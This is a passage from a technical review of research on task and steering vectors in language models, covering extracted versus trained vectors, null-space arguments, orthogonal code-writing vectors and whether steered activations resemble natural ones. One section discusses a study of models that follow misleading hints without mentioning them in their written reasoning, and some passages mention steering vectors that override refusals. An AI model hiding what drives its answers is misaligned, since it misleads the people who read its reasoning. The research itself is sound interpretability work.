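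These models are tiny and their tasks are artificial, so large language models may behave differently. But the results show that a failed extraction is poor evidence that a model lacks information about the task. They also make successful extraction from a large model more interesting, because in-context learning does not guarantee that extraction will work.

### What is inside an extracted vector

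In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) mainly studied Gemma 1 2B and obtained each extracted vector by averaging the activations of the arrows at layer 12. They broke each vector into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many respond to something recognisable in the text.

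Simply running a task vector through the autoencoder gave more than ten features on average. Most had nothing to do with the task, and the reconstructed vector was less effective than the original. One reason is that the autoencoder had learned from single activations, while the vector was an average of many. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the weight w of each feature by gradient descent, using 24 pairs of words per task:

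loss(w) = −log p(correct answers) + λ·Σ|w|

The first term keeps the features that help the model answer, and the second pushes the other weights towards zero. Across several models, this cleaning removed 50–80% of the features while preserving the vector's effect, and in some cases it improved the effect. The improvement is unsurprising because the procedure trains on the correct answers, which also means the cleaned vector is no longer purely extracted.

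Some of the surviving features become active just before the model has to complete a task. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. In prompts with examples, about 90% of their total activation was on the arrows. In ordinary text, the antonym feature is active on "and" in phrases like "hot and cold", before the opposite appears. The cleaning loss did not reward this, so it is independent evidence that the feature is related to opposites.

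Kharlapenko and colleagues also injected the features one at a time into prompts without examples. Most of the strong ones helped with a single task or a few related ones. Several translation tasks shared a feature, so it couldn't specify the language by itself. The main comparison leaves out weak effects, and the pattern is less clear when they are included. A typical task vector contained a few features that clearly helped with its task and others with weaker, less specific effects.

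A different group of features, called task-detection features, recognises the task in the examples. About 97% of their activation was on the answers, such as "cold" in "hot → cold", and none was on the arrows, so a vector averaged from the arrows largely misses them. When the researchers removed the detection features at layer 11, the execution features at layer 12 became much less active for most tasks. The extracted vector therefore mostly captures the result of task recognition that has already happened elsewhere in the prompt.

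Function vectors also mix the task with the language and format of the prompts they were extracted from. Opiełka and colleagues found that antonym vectors from French prompts pushed the model towards French antonyms, while those from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. The model may well use this format information, since the format helps determine the right answer in the original prompt, but the name "antonym vector" leaves out much of what the vector contains.

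### Whether models use what extraction finds

Extraction has a good defence because the vector comes from activations the model produced on known prompts. Researchers can rerun those prompts and check whether the activations or attention heads used to build the vector affect the model's output.

Han and colleagues measured how clearly the activations separate one task from another. In one set of tasks, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick out the first noun, verb or other kind of word from a sentence. In another, it had to combine two binary numbers with an unnamed operation such as AND or XOR. The inputs looked alike across the tasks in each set, so differences between the activations should mostly reflect the task. For each activation, they found the ten most similar ones and guessed its task by majority vote. They call the share of correct guesses task decodability.

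Tasks with higher decodability generally had higher accuracy, and the pattern also held in Llama 3.1 70B and three Gemma 2 models. Injecting the average activation for a task improved performance by up to about 14% for tasks that were well separated from the others, such as nouns and AND, but only by about 2% for poorly separated tasks, such as adjectives and XOR. Han and colleagues conclude that the model first encodes the task in its activations and then decodes it by applying a procedure suited to that task.

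They saw the two steps develop together in another small transformer, trained on four types of regression problem. Its errors fell during training as its activations for the four types moved apart. When the researchers replaced its activations on one type with the average for another, its errors rose sharply. This is evidence that the later layers used the problem type encoded in the activations.

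Decodability in a language model is weaker evidence. A common task may be both easy to recognise and easy to perform, so decodability and accuracy could rise together for that reason alone. High decodability also doesn't guarantee high accuracy. On the word-class tasks, changing the prompt raised average decodability from 0.68 to 0.97 but accuracy only from 25.5% to 34.4%. Fine-tuning the first ten layers gave similar decodability, 0.95, and an accuracy of 69.4%. With the changed prompt, a simple classifier could nearly always identify the task, yet the model usually answered wrongly. Either the model had identified the task but couldn't perform it, or the classifier relied on information that the later layers did not use.

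Removing attention heads tests more directly whether the model uses them. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on 26 tasks by Todd's method, then measured how well the models did on 19 other tasks with the highest-scoring heads disabled. To disable a head, they replaced its output with its average over all the tasks, which erases what the head contributes to any particular task.

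For comparison, they also disabled random heads and induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Many in the field had thought induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy far more, especially in the larger models. Heads that score highly on one measure tend to score highly on the other, so the researchers repeated the experiment while sparing the top heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random ones.

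*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) later found the same ordering in three models: an ordinary one, one that gains layers during training, and one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt learning from examples more than removing induction heads did, although the second and third models relied more on induction heads than the first.

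Yin and Steinhardt's result is good evidence that models use these heads when they learn from examples. Some damage was likely, because Todd's method picks heads that influence the answer. But Yin and Steinhardt tested on different tasks, and they removed the heads while the model ran on ordinary prompts instead of adding the heads' outputs to runs on corrupted ones.

Disabling heads is less conclusive about the function vector itself. It erases everything that varies in a head's output, including information about the query, while the function vector contains only the average output for one task. In Pythia 2.8B, removing the function-vector heads hurt in-context learning, as in the other models, but adding the function vector built from those heads to prompts with shuffled answers did not recover most of the lost accuracy.

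Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the vector's contents more directly. They took prompts with 32 examples and subtracted single features at the arrows. Accuracy fell, but subtracting features had a much less task-specific effect than adding them had, and subtracting features unrelated to the task also did considerable harm. The result was clearer when they removed whole sets of features that influenced the answers on ordinary prompts. This mostly harmed the intended task and closely related tasks, although they had to remove several hundred features to do serious damage.

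An extracted vector is computed from the model's activations, so researchers start with evidence that the vector, or at least the activations used to compute it, occurs in the model. A successful injection adds evidence that the vector affects the model's behavior. To show that the model uses the vector, researchers have to interfere with the model while it reads ordinary examples. With a trained vector, they start with evidence only of an effect. Before they can show that the model uses it, they have to find it, or something close to it, among the activations the model produces by itself.

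## Whether equal behaviour implies the same direction

An obvious way to look for a trained vector among the model's own activations is to compare it with the vector extracted for the same task. Researchers usually measure the cosine similarity between the two, and it is often low. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues on out-of-context reasoning, for instance, trained vectors for functions had little in common with extracted ones. But vectors with the same effect don't, in general, have to point in the same direction, so low similarity doesn't show that they represent different things.

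### Directions that make no difference

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector v to an activation h, and the later layers turn the result into outputs o, such as the logits. If v is small enough,

o(h + v) ≈ o(h) + Jv

J is a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one number in the activation changes. Now take a vector n for which Jn = 0. Then

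J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

To this approximation, v and v + n have the same effect on the outputs for any vector n in the null space of J.

In a small example, the activations are three numbers, the output is a single number, and J = (1, 1, 0). Adding v raises the output by the sum of v's first two numbers, and the third has no effect. The vectors (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) both raise the output by 2, although they are orthogonal.

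Suppose a vector starts at (0, 0, 0) and is trained to raise the output by 2. The gradient of any loss on this output is a multiple of J, so every step moves the vector along the line through (1, 1, 0). Training ends at (1, 1, 0), the shortest vector with an effect of 2. The third number stays at zero because changing it would not lower the loss.

An extracted vector contains whatever the examples changed. Suppose they make the earlier layers add 1 to each of the first two numbers and 3 to the third, perhaps because the third number records that the prompt is a list. Subtraction then gives (1, 1, 3). Its effect is also 2, but its cosine similarity with the trained vector is only

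(1·1 + 1·1 + 0·3) / (√2 · √11) ≈ 0.43

If the 3 were 20, the effect would still be 2, but the similarity would fall to 0.07. The trained vector would still be exactly the part of the extracted vector that affects the output, so the low similarity would understate how much the two have in common.

Training adjusts a vector according to its effect on the later layers, while extraction also records what the earlier layers produced, whether or not it affects this output. Todd and colleagues suspected that extracted vectors contain a good deal besides the task, and Kharlapenko and colleagues found that they do. Low similarity between a trained and an extracted vector is therefore unsurprising, even if they share everything that matters for the answer. Comparing their effects, Jv for each, would be more informative than comparing the vectors.

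The example also shows why repeated training can give different vectors. Training that starts at (0, 0, 5) ends at (1, 1, 5), and training that starts at (0, 0, −5) ends at (1, 1, −5). Both trained vectors have an effect of 2, yet their cosine similarity is −0.85. Differences in starting values may help explain why Wang and colleagues got dissimilar vectors from different random seeds, while Yang and colleagues' vectors for one task clustered together.

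Extraction is much more repeatable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares mean-difference vectors computed from random subsets of 36 datasets with vectors computed from 500 pairs of activations. For most datasets, 100 pairs were enough for a similarity above 0.9, and 150 pairs for one above 0.95. But an average stabilises as the sample grows whether or not the later layers respond to it, so a stable vector may still consist mostly of numbers that don't affect the behaviour. In the example, extraction would return (1, 1, 20) every time, and the 20 would be as stable as the rest.

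The vectors' lengths also matter. Shrinking (1, 1, 20) to the length of (1, 1, 0) reduces its effect from 2 to 0.14. More generally, if there is only one output and a trained vector points along J, an extracted vector of the same length has the trained vector's effect multiplied by their cosine similarity. So in the linear picture, these two vectors cannot have equal effects if their similarity is near zero.

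### Four ways to make a model mention a hint

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, seem to have found something close to this. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. The researchers wanted a steering vector that would make the models mention the hint, and they built it in four ways:

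| Vector | How they made it |
|---|---|
| Contrastive | Mean activation on the model's answers that mention the hint, minus the mean on those that don't |
| Synthetic | The same subtraction, with answers written from templates |
| Specific trained | Gradient descent to make answers that mention this hint likely |
| Generic trained | Gradient descent to make one fixed text likely, in which the model resolves to consider any hints |

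They scaled all four vectors to the same length and added them to every token the model generated. GPT-5 nano judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. With Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, each vector raised the rate of mentions by 24 to 28 percentage points. The contrastive vector raised it from 62% to almost 90%.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the directions of vectors built on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In Gemma 3 12B, the cosine similarity was 0.80 between the two mean-difference vectors and 0.43 between the two trained vectors. Between a trained vector and a mean-difference vector, its absolute value was at most 0.03, and in the two smaller models it was at most 0.04. Random vectors in spaces this large typically have similarities of about 0.02, so the two kinds of vector were close to unrelated in direction. Nguyen and colleagues conclude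 that similar behaviour does not imply a shared direction.

The conclusion is probably right, but the large effects and the low similarities come from different vectors. The researchers injected the MMLU vectors at layer 10 and the GPQA vectors at layer 15. On GPQA, the contrastive vector raised the rate by only 6 points (90% confidence interval ±9 points), so it may have had no effect there. Measuring the similarities between the four MMLU vectors would be a better test.

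The smaller models can't fill this gap. In Gemma 3 4B, steering had almost no effect on any of the three datasets. In Qwen 3.5 9B, it had almost none on MMLU or on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and only a slight one on GPQA. Vectors with so little effect could easily point in different directions.

Even for Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, the effect does not look linear. Doubling or tripling the contrastive vector's length left the gain at 26 to 28 points, whereas a linear effect would have doubled or tripled. The effect may already have reached its limit at the smallest strength, or many disturbances of this size may make the model more likely to mention the hint. Steering with a random vector of the same length would help to rule out the second explanation, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report doing this. That explanation is a greater concern on GPQA, where the contrastive vector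 made the model start mentioning the hint in 22% of cases and stop mentioning it in another 16%. On MMLU the figures were 29% and 3%, which looks much more like a consistent push towards mentioning the hint.

Equal effects at low similarity have a less troubling explanation. The training loss rewarded particular texts, while the judge checked for any mention of the hint. The two goals may depend on different directions, so training may not have found the direction that raises the judge's score fastest. The trained and extracted vectors could then be like (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), which have different components but reach the same score.

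Extracted vectors can also have similar effects while pointing in different directions. Nguyen and colleagues built contrastive vectors for Gemma 3 12B on each dataset. The BBH vector, from layer 3, had a similarity of only 0.04 with the MMLU vector, from layer 10, yet it also made the model mention hints more often on MMLU. The vectors with low similarity to others mostly came from very early layers, so some of the difference may come from the layers rather than the data. When they rebuilt the synthetic vectors for four kinds of hint at a single middle layer, the vectors' average similarity was 0.88.

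The evidence for equal behaviour also covers very few measures. Most of the further tests, such as whether the vectors work with other hints or reduce the hidden use of a hint, used only the contrastive vectors. The trained vectors might have behaved differently in those tests.

### The claim that no steering vector is identifiable

A vector is identifiable if the available observations single it out from all others. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering vectors are never identifiable without further assumptions. They prove that, within the linear approximation, every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents that point in other directions and change the outputs in the same way. Their proof is the derivation above, which adds multiples of a null vector to v.

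They tested this at the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with vectors for five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each vector was the mean difference in activations over 50 pairs of prompts. One formality pair consisted of a request for a professional email about quarterly performance and a request for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. Classifiers then scored how strongly each model's answers showed the trait.

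In the main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random unit vector orthogonal to v and checked whether the scores changed on 100 new prompts. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Chance alone could produce values like these, since two independent samples of 100 answers from the same vector would differ by about 0.11 on average.

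They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations, the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, while the absolute value of d never exceeded about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.54, yet d was only 0.19.

Venkatesh and Kurapath do not give the length of v, which affects how surprising the main result is. They added a vector of length 1. If v had length 10, for example, adding that vector would turn v by less than six degrees, and we would expect nearly the same answers whether or not J has a null space.

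The paper's appendix describes a better test, which added a random vector as long as v. This moved the next-token logits 54% to 105% as far as v had. The models evidently responded to these random directions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of the space has no effect on the outputs.

Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion from the same data, based on the ratio

R = (logit change from adding an orthogonal vector to v) / (logit change from replacing v with a random vector)

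R was between 0.47 and 0.73, and the researchers take values below 1 to mean that orthogonal additions do relatively little. However, replacing v should change the logits more than adding a vector does, because it removes v's effect as well as adding another. If all the vectors moved the logits equally far in unrelated directions, adding one would change the logits by some distance a, and replacing v would change them by √(a² + a²). R would then be 1/√2, or about 0.71, even without any null space. In Qwen, R was close to this, between 0.67 and 0.73.

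They also offer a different explanation, which fits the logits better. A random addition may change the outputs without consistently favouring formal or informal words, so the formality score stays the same. This is plausible, but it makes the vectors equivalent only on that score. To a first approximation, a single score depends on one direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so a vector can vary in the other 4,095 without changing the score, just as J = (1, 1, 0) left two dimensions out of three free.

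It is also unclear how strongly the vectors steered the models. Every d compares one steered model with another, so it would also be small if neither vector had much effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shifted behaviour, and they plot the trait scores at several strengths, but they give no effect size for steering compared with no steering. The formality vector moved Llama's logits by a Euclidean distance of 119, which is about a third of a logit per token if spread evenly over some 128,000 tokens.

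The sentiment result makes this question more pressing because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since a vector and its reverse describe the same axis. If effects are linear, reversing a vector reverses its effect. A component that matched v only because v had little effect on sentiment would therefore still match v when reversed. Testing the component in both directions would easily check for this.

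Other results are less favourable to equivalence. When the researchers tried 50 random directions for each trait, d averaged between 0.24 and 0.29, above their own threshold, for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a test with different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to the classifiers having higher variance on these traits. But d divides by the standard deviation, so a noisier classifier should normally make it smaller.

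### When a null space exists

The proposition requires J to have a null space. A matrix with more columns than rows always has one, but J has only 4,096 columns and about 128,000 rows, one for each token in Llama's vocabulary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that J could therefore have full rank, in which case every direction would change some logit. They argue that in practice most directions change the logits very little.

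Their evidence is that Llama's activations on 200 prompts varied appreciably in only 57 to 63 directions. If they used one activation per prompt, they could not have found more than 199. More importantly, the count reflects the activations that earlier layers produce on ordinary prompts, whereas J describes what later layers respond to. In the small example, the third number could vary enormously between prompts and still have no effect on the output. Conversely, later layers could respond strongly to a direction in which ordinary activations hardly vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath say they have not verified that the two spaces coincide.

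Another difficulty is that J depends on the input while a steering vector stays the same, so a vector that is null for one prompt may not be null for the next. If J is (1, 1, 0) for one prompt and (1, 0, 1) for another, only multiples of (1, −1, −1) have no effect on either. A third prompt with J = (0, 1, 1) rules out those too, leaving only the zero vector.

Null directions are not always shared between inputs. Models such as Llama rescale the final-layer activation to a standard size before the unembedding, so making it slightly longer has practically no effect on the logits. The null direction here is the activation itself, which is different for every input. Venkatesh and Kurapath do not expect more prompts to help, because they think the model's weights determine a null space common to all prompts. This may be approximately true, but they assume it and do not measure it.

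Whether task vectors that produce equal behaviour must share a direction depends on which outputs have to match. The training loss for Yang and colleagues' antonym vector depends only on the probabilities of 240 correct answers. To a first approximation, keeping these probabilities fixed imposes 240 equations on the vector's 4,096 numbers, so the vector can change in at least 3,856 dimensions without affecting the loss. Adding the 400 test words would still leave at least 3,456. A trained vector therefore isn't identifiable from its accuracy on a few hundred words. The proposition doesn't establish whether it would be identifiable from the full output on every possible prompt.

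Researchers can make a vector unique by adding assumptions. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper on the same argument, considers structural assumptions including statistical independence and sparsity, according to its abstract. Venkatesh and Kurapath's longer paper does not test whether such assumptions would recover an identifiable vector.

In the small example, the shortest vector with an effect of 2 is (1, 1, 0). The vectors with that effect and the fewest non-zero numbers are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). The result depends on whether the researcher assumes short vectors or sparse ones, so a researcher who wants to call it the model's own representation needs a reason to think the model tends to use that kind of vector.

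### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that produce code

Gradient descent is a more direct way to look for equivalent vectors than random additions. Jacob G-W (2024) used it in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, working with Qwen 1.5 1.8B Chat, whose activations have 2,048 numbers. The search began with a vector at layer 8 that made the model answer in Python. This vector came from an earlier search for additions of a fixed length that changed the activations at layer 16 as much as possible.

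Jacob G-W then trained a series of new vectors at layer 8. Each had to reproduce the layer 16 activations that the first vector caused, and each had to be orthogonal to all the vectors before it:

make h₁₆(new vector) as close as possible to h₁₆(first vector), with new vector · earlier vector = 0 for every earlier one

A space of 2,048 dimensions can hold at most 2,048 such vectors. The method produced 1,558 before the vectors began shrinking to zero. Jacob G-W judged them mostly by reading the model's answers to a request it would normally refuse. More than 800 vectors made the model answer with code. Most of the code was Python, though the 893rd vector produced what looks like JavaScript. Around that point, the vectors became less reliable, and after about the 1,030th the model usually refused or complied in ordinary prose. The method also found about 800 vectors that made the model answer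 as if it were an alien, and a similar number that made it pose science problems.

The later code vectors needed lengths of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, and they stopped working when Jacob G-W shrank them to 7. A simple explanation is that there is one true code direction and every vector in the series contains a little of it.

Geometry limits how much each vector can contain. For any direction u, the squared cosine similarities between u and a set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1. If 800 vectors all have the same similarity c with u, then

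800·c² ≤ 1, so c ≤ 0.035

A vector of length 20 would then have a component of at most 0.7 along u. The explanation requires that a vector of length 0.7 in the right direction could have the same effect as the original vector of length 7. That isn't impossible, since the original search was for any large change, not for the most efficient way to produce code.

But if this explanation were right, averages of the vectors should also work. An average would have the same component along u as each vector, and the parts that differ between the vectors would partly cancel. Instead, averaging the first two vectors gave a mixture of code and refusals, averaging three made the model comply without writing code, and averaging 20 gave a refusal.

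A commenter on the post pointed out that averaging n orthogonal vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length 20/√n, which is about 7 when n is 8. The averages might have failed because they were too short. When Jacob G-W scaled them back up, the averages of the code vectors produced code, but the results for the other behaviours were less consistent.

This rescues the idea that the vectors' effects combine, but it does not rescue the single direction, because the averages should have worked without being longer. The pattern is closer to what we would see if the effect depended on how far the vector reaches into a large set of directions, for example

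effect ≈ k · (length of the vector's part within that set)²

One vector of length 20 would then have the same effect as a rescaled average of length 20, and an ordinary average of n vectors would have 1/n of that effect. A squared length does not depend on the sign of the vector, so the formula also predicts that the reversed vectors would produce code.

The code vectors therefore show more than the null-space argument does. A null vector has no effect by itself, and adding it to a working vector changes the direction but not the effect. Each of the several hundred orthogonal code vectors works alone. Another commenter found that random vectors had much less effect in GPT-2 than random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. This gives some support to Venkatesh and Kurapath's view that many directions do little, at least in practice. It also makes it less likely that any vector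 of length 20 would have produced code in Qwen.

### Whether the vectors share a representation further up

A third commenter suggested an explanation for the whole puzzle, which is that the layers between 8 and 16 are nonlinear and so can turn orthogonal inputs into nearly parallel outputs. The commenter gave the model the question "How do I feed the cat?", added the code vectors one at a time, and compared the activations at layer 16. Most of the vectors produced activations with high cosine similarity to those produced by the first. The similarity was low for random vectors, and it was also lower for vectors near the end of the series, which often failed to produce code.

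On this view, the 800 vectors are different ways of producing one representation of writing code, which the model forms by layer 16. The model could then have a single representation even though there is no single direction at layer 8. Similarly, in the small example, (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) are orthogonal, but J maps them to the same result.

The similarity at layer 16 is much weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. Jacob G-W trained the vectors to match the first one at that layer, so high similarity there shows that the training worked. The comparison with random vectors shows that activations at layer 16 are not all alike, but not that the vectors would have converged without being trained to.

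Some convergence is also unavoidable by the last layer, so convergence is more informative when it occurs well before the output, at a layer not included in the loss. One could, for instance, train code vectors only to produce the target text and to be orthogonal, then see at which layer their effects begin to align.

Cheng and colleagues come closer to this with their refusal vectors, which worked largely through the same connections although neither the subtraction nor the training losses required them to. It is therefore reasonable to say that several directions can activate a single refusal mechanism. This may not be true of other behaviours, such as the mathematical reasoning studied in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, where vectors at different layers seem to use different mechanisms.

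Even when different vectors produce the same activations, the model may not reach that state without steering. Jacob G-W optimised the later vectors to match the layer 16 activations caused by the first vector, which came from a search for large changes. The case for a shared representation would be much stronger if those activations resembled the ones the model has when a user asks for a Python program. Without that comparison, the 800 vectors may have in common only the state that the first search found.

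Researchers would need to make the same comparison for antonyms. A trained vector with low similarity to an extracted one could still have the same effect a few layers later, and that effect could match what the examples do to the model. Researchers would have to show both to argue that the trained vector reveals a representation. Low cosine similarity at the layer where they injected it would not be enough to argue that it doesn't.

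## Whether trained vectors resemble the model's natural activations and can be read

A trained vector that points in a different direction from the extracted one can still put the model in a state that ordinary text produces, but it can also put the model in a state unlike any that text produces. The model's later layers learned to process activations that came from text, and that training did not determine how they respond to other activations. A vector that depends on those responses may work through mechanisms that ordinary inputs never engage, and tracing its effects would then reveal little about how the model uses examples.

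A comparison with natural activations should use h + θ, the activation after the trained vector θ is added. θ itself often represents a difference between two activations, so there is no reason to expect it to resemble one.

A trained vector can also resemble natural activations by having a similar norm (length), by being close to one of them, or by exactly matching one that some text produces. Meeting one of these criteria doesn't guarantee meeting the next. Suppose activations have three numbers and the model has only seven natural ones, one for each day of the week, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 in the first two numbers. The vector (0, 0, 1) has the same norm as all seven, but it is about 1.41 away from each of them, while neighbouring days are only 0.87 apart. A vector 0.001 away from Monday's activation has nearly the same norm as the natural activations, but no text produces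 it exactly.

The norm is the least informative of these measures, because a researcher can rescale any vector to the usual length.

### Whether any text produces the steered state

By the strictest standard, a steered activation resembles a natural one only if some prompt produces exactly that activation. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) treat the model as a function from prompts to activations and prove that, under their assumptions, the probability that such a prompt exists is zero.

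A random steering vector has no chance of moving an activation produced by one prompt exactly onto an activation produced by another. One could list all possible prompts, but the possible activations form a continuum, so prompts reach only scattered points in it.

A mean-difference vector isn't random, because it comes from the same weights as the activations it changes. For two prompts s and s′, Mishra and colleagues therefore define

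g(w) = ‖activation for s′ − steered activation for s‖²

where w stands for all the model's weights. This function is zero only if the two activations coincide. It is also analytic, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has no chance of hitting. To rule out the first possibility, it is enough to find one setting of the weights where g is not zero, and the researchers construct one by switching off most of the network.

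The proof applies only if the functions inside the feedforward networks are analytic, as the common GELU function is. The weights must also have started as a random draw and gone through a finite number of gradient steps, and the mean difference must come from at least two prompts on each side. With one prompt on each side, the result could fail because adding Yang and colleagues' difference θ exactly reproduces a natural activation.

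The proof also assumes that no position holds the same token in every prompt on one side. Prompts for task vectors often violate this assumption because they all end in the same arrow, although Mishra and colleagues write that all practical sets of prompts satisfy it. The proof can probably be repaired, because in the step that deals with final tokens, an arrow shared by both sides would cancel in the subtraction.

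The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers. At 16 bits per number, an activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 2 to the power of 65,536 possible values. There are even more possible prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some prompts must share an activation. "Probability zero" is therefore no longer literally true, although this doesn't make any particular steered activation reachable. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover such rounding, and their experiments gave similar results in a model with 4-bit weights.

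Strict reachability therefore gives no reason to trust most extracted vectors more than trained ones. A mean-difference vector fails the test, and a function vector, which sums averages from many prompts, very probably fails it too. None of the theorems deals with vectors trained on correct answers, but training is very unlikely to land exactly on one of the scattered points.

Hendel's substitution is a partial exception. The activation that Hendel and colleagues put at the arrow came from a real prompt, so the model is in a natural state at that position. But the query word's activation comes from a different prompt, and no single text produces both. Mishra and colleagues also show that a steering vector chosen to match a natural activation at one token almost surely fails to match one at the next. This matters less for tasks with one-token answers, because the model stops before it processes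 the next token.

The experiments used three models with at most about a billion parameters and two steering vectors, one for refusal and one for a malicious persona. A search algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one produced the recorded activation, then moved to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time.

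We can learn little from that failure. No text precedes the first token, so its activation can take only as many values as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and almost any addition would produce a mismatch. When the researchers picked the nearest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match, they usually recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering. The steered activations were therefore usually still closer to those of the original tokens than to those of any other tokens at the same positions. The models behaved as if unsteered when given the recovered prompts.

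The search covered only prompts of the same length as the original. To try longer ones, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the request. In Llama 3.2 1B, the examples eventually had a similar effect on the model's answers to the refusal vector, but the activations moved further from the steered ones as examples were added. They conclude that examples and steering work by different means. The distances alone don't establish this, because much of what the examples change in an activation may have no effect on the behaviour. They leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones, which is the more useful question here.

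### Whether training for natural outputs leads to natural activations

The best evidence that optimisation can find natural activations comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for questions with the same answer to get one point per day, then fitted a smooth curve through the seven points. The curve is a loop with the days in order.

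The model's output probabilities also form a loop. When the answer is Friday, most of the probability is on Friday and much of the rest is on Thursday and Saturday. Wurgaft and colleagues did the same for months, letters and people's ages. In all four tasks, distances along the curve of activations closely matched distances along the curve of outputs (correlations of 0.89 to 0.999). Straight-line distances between activations matched less well (0.36 to 0.89).

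They then moved the activation from one answer to another. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the values in between, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along a straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated tokens near the middle sometimes received more probability than any single answer. In the circle example, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, far from every natural activation.

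This suggests that leaving the natural range does affect behaviour. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, though, because the researchers replaced the whole activation when following the straight line. When following the curve, they replaced only the part within the 64 directions in which the activations vary most and left the rest of each prompt's activation unchanged.

The experiment that bears most directly on trained vectors ran in the opposite direction. Wurgaft and colleagues took a path along the curve of outputs, such as the one from Thursday to Sunday, and marked 20 points on it. Each point is a target distribution q over the possible answers, with one extra category for all other tokens. They then searched for a path of activations that would produce these outputs in 16 prompts. The search started from the straight line between the two average activations and adjusted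 ten vectors that define the path, using gradients of the loss

loss = ½ Σ (√p − √q)²

where p is the model's distribution with the activation in place. The loss doesn't mention the curve of activations. If the optimised path nevertheless bends towards that curve, producing natural outputs has led the search to more natural activations.

The researchers measured this with a version of R², which is 1 if a path lies exactly on the curve and falls as the path moves away from it:

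| Answers | Optimised path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

For weekdays, the mean squared distance from the curve was 23% of the optimised path's own variance. For ages, it was more than half, so the resemblance is fairly weak. Still, in all four tasks the optimised paths were much closer to the curve than the straight paths were.

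We shouldn't expect the same from an ordinary trained vector, because this search had far less freedom. It could change the activation only along the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most, and the components in all other directions kept their values from the prompt. A task vector for the same model can change the activation in all 4,096 dimensions, and a loss on a few outputs leaves most of them unconstrained.

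For months, letters and ages, the researchers added a small penalty on unusual norms to keep the search, already limited to 32 directions, from drifting into what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". So a loss on outputs alone may produce solutions of an unnatural size, even when the search starts between two natural activations and stays within their main directions.

The score is also lenient, because Wurgaft and colleagues first projected both paths onto the directions that account for 99% of the variance of the path along the natural curve. An optimised path could deviate greatly in any other direction without lowering its R². The natural curve is also an estimate, since it is interpolated between the averages.

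The training target may matter most. Wurgaft and colleagues' search had to reproduce a whole distribution, including the small probabilities on neighbouring days. Yang and colleagues' loss for task vectors rewards only the probability of the correct answer. If the model naturally gives Friday 90%, the loss rewards a vector for raising that further, which leads to outputs the model doesn't normally produce. The first term in LIVE's loss is closer to Wurgaft and colleagues' target because it rewards matching the model's own outputs when given 32 examples.

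They obtained a much closer match in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, where the search could use all 64 dimensions of the network's encoding of a frame. The optimised paths were on average 0.29 away from the natural curve, compared with 2.22 for straight lines. But the researchers computed the "output" probabilities here from the distances between an encoding and points on the curve. Matching them therefore practically fixes the encoding's position, much as distances to several known landmarks fix a location on a map. The more useful finding is that the optimised path also left the natural curve when the target path left the natural outputs.

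The language tasks also concern which answer the model gives, and only a few layers remain to turn the activation into that answer. A task vector is inserted at an earlier layer and has to work for many queries with different answers. Wurgaft and colleagues say that more abstract concepts, such as refusal, have not been tested.

### Reading a soft prompt through its nearest words

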